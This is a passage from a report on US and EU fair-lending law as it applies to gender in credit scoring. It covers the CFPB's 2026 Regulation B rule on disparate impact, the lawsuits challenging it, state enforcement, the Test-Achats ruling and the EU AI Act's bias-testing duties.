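The other change restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for people who would otherwise be refused credit or offered worse terms. For-profit lenders could previously reserve such a program for women and ask applicants' sex to check who qualified. The new rule forbids them to use sex, race, color or national origin to decide who qualifies. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center argue in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this practically eliminates for-profit programs for historically underserved groups.

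### The dispute over the statute's wording

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" sex and other traits. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this ban covers disparate impact. When the Court recognized disparate-impact claims under other laws, it emphasized wording about effects. Employment law, for example, covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or sex. The CFPB argues that the credit act contains no comparable phrase and that the original Regulation B relied only on congressional committee reports.

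Critics, including consumer advocates in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), reply that "on the basis of" refers to effects. Others note that the Supreme Court used the phrase to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*. The CFPB responds that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" in that case without apparent distinction. That is a good answer, since a phrase that judges use for both kinds of discrimination can't show which kind Congress meant.

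The critics have a stronger argument based on section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Like the credit act, it forbids lenders to "discriminate" and doesn't mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB points out that section 805 also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and the other protected traits. That exemption would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the credit act, by contrast, cover practices such as asking about marital status, which would otherwise be evidence of disparate treatment.

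Critics also cite the credit act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". To them, this suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless violations. Both readings are plausible, so the provision doesn't settle the matter.

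The act's history supports the critics more clearly. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the new rule object that Congress had written the ban on discrimination two years earlier, but Congress reenacted the whole act in 1976, when it added race and other traits, so the report concerns wording still in force. According to one comment, Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination.

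The CFPB considers this history too weak to outweigh the text. Courts that follow the Supreme Court's recent emphasis on statutory wording may agree. Few appeals courts have examined the question closely. By the CFPB's count, two have accepted disparate-impact claims under the act without analyzing its text, and two others have assumed that such claims exist without deciding the issue.

The agency also argues on policy grounds that lenders trying to limit their liability might consider sex or race when they design a policy, or might avoid policies that would expand credit. Opponents replied that the proposal gave no examples of lenders considering sex or race for this reason. It is hard to test whether lenders avoid policies that would expand credit, because they rarely announce products they decided not to offer.

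### Lawsuits and federal enforcement

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, both nonprofits, filed the first in federal court in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, together with two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs ask the court to set the rule aside. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the act and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the CFPB skipped required procedures. They also challenge the appointment of the CFPB's acting director.

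On October 29, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts. Their complaint covers all three changes, according to Rouzer's press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* says the case widens an ongoing legal battle. Neither case had produced a reported ruling by early December, and the rule remains in force.

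Despite the rule, a borrower could still sue and argue that the act covers disparate impact, because courts, not agencies, have the final word on what a statute means. However, the act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A borrower might therefore persuade a court that the act covers disparate impact and still be unable to collect damages for a loan decision made while the rule was in force.

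Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. On August 7 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit act against many lenders that are not banks, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims but continue to bring disparate-treatment claims. It also dropped compliance obligations for three companies that had settled earlier cases, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the Justice Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development among the agencies that have rejected the doctrine or stepped back from it.

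*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so the only reliable way for a business to avoid liability is to balance its outcomes by race and sex. A lender that approves high-risk women by lottery is balancing outcomes in this way. The description fits less well when a lender chooses between two models before anyone applies, because the chosen model then scores everyone by the same formula.

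In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. But the Court noted that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. The law is unsettled on whether this reasoning protects lenders that search for less discriminatory models.

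The FTC also criticizes the statistics behind many cases, calling the four-fifths benchmark "suspect" and citing high error rates in BISG, a method that infers race from surname and address. BISG does make errors, but random errors shrink a measured gap, so a lender claiming that BISG created a disparity would need evidence that the errors were related to its approvals.

### What housing law and state law still cover

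The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, because the Supreme Court has ruled that it does and no agency can overrule the Court. The act covers sex, so a woman denied a mortgage can still use the three-step argument. Unlike the credit act, it does not cover marital status or age. It also does not apply to credit cards, car loans, student loans or most personal loans. Most of the lenders whose scoring models earlier sections examined, including Upstart and the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, make these kinds of loans.

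State law now matters more for those loans. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. A lender that operates nationally may find it simpler to test one model and use it in every state than to keep a separate model for the strict ones. For this reason, one commenter on the federal rule predicted that banks' compliance programs would hardly change.

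Massachusetts has applied disparate impact to a scoring model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms. It also alleged that the company automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models.

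A college's default rate may well help predict whether a graduate will repay, so the dispute resembles the one over Upstart's education data. The parties settled, so no court had to decide whether the input improved predictions enough to justify its effect, or whether an adjusted version would have worked about as well. The settlement concerned race and immigration status, and the state has not shown that it would pursue a gender gap in the same way.

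### The European Union

The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services covers lending. It prohibits direct discrimination, which is close to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is legal only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove there was none.

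The directive originally let member states make an exception for insurers, who could charge women and men different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exception, effective December 21, 2012. The court reasoned that an exception with no time limit defeated the directive's goal of equal premiums.

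In *Test-Achats*, a case about insurance rather than credit, the court rejected the argument that an accurate statistical difference is enough to justify treating women and men differently. Insurers had often charged young women less than young men for car insurance because young women had fewer serious accidents. Ending that practice moved some of the cost of men's accidents to women, just as a gender-blind credit model can make women pay for men's defaults.

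Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal applied the same principle to lending in 2018, when it ruled against a credit company that had refused to finance a man's online purchase. The company's scoring system gave women more points than men and Swedish speakers more than Finnish speakers. The man would have qualified if he had been a woman. The tribunal objected that the company had relied on statistics about groups instead of examining his income and finances.

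The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document how the system works and arrange for human oversight. Lenders must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

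The AI Act does not set a maximum gap between women and men or specify a fairness measure. A developer could therefore report good calibration and leave out approval rates, or the reverse. The directive on equal treatment would still determine whether a particular gap was legal.

### Where lenders may use gender

Singapore allows lenders to use gender in credit scoring, which US and EU law prohibit. AB Bank Zambia has given women extra points in its credit scores. Mexico takes gender into account in banks' reserves rather than in their credit scores.

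In the earlier example, 1,000 applicants have identical records, but only the women's actual risk is below the cutoff. Where the law permits gender as an input, the lender can approve the women. An EU lender must give all the applicants the same score, so it denies all 1,000, but it can record their gender and discover that the score overstates women's risk. A US credit card lender would also deny everyone, and it would usually have no record of which applicants were women.

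### Who can collect gender, and who sees the results

Outside mortgages, US lenders can generally ask applicants their sex only to test their own compliance. The Federal Reserve Board (2003) added this exception to the ban on asking. The credit act encourages such self-tests by letting a lender withhold the results from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any problems it finds. But this protection covers only tests that produce new information, so it does not cover the easier test of inferring gender from first names already in the lender's files.

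The ban on asking about gender will loosen somewhat for small-business loans. Congress amended the credit act in 2010 to make lenders report whether applicants' businesses are owned by women or minorities. Under the CFPB's revised rule, lenders must comply from January 1, 2028. Researchers could then compare approval rates for businesses owned by women and men without guessing the owners' gender.

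In the EU, lenders can generally record gender for a legitimate purpose because data protection law does not treat it as especially sensitive. Ethnicity is much harder to collect, although the AI Act lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. An EU auditor can therefore test credit card lending for gender gaps more easily than for racial ones, while an auditor of US mortgages can test for both.

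| | US mortgages | Other US consumer credit | EU consumer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the lender ask applicants' gender? | Required | Only for a self-test, with few exceptions | Generally yes |
| May the model use gender? | No | No | No |
| Is a neutral rule with unequal effects open to challenge? | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | In some states; disputed under federal law | Yes |
| Must anyone test the model for bias? | No general federal duty | No general federal duty; some settlements require it | Developers of AI systems, from December 2027 |
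| Who sees the results? | The public sees decisions on applications but not the lender's own tests | Usually only the lender and its regulators | Mainly the developer, lenders and regulators |

Some industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race and gender to check for unequal outcomes, because state law and the Fair Housing Act give lenders reason to keep doing so. But federal agencies no longer pursue disparate impact, so a lender that finds a gap in its credit-card approvals faces less legal risk if it leaves the gap in place. Outsiders are unlikely to learn about the gap unless a state investigates or the lender opens its records.
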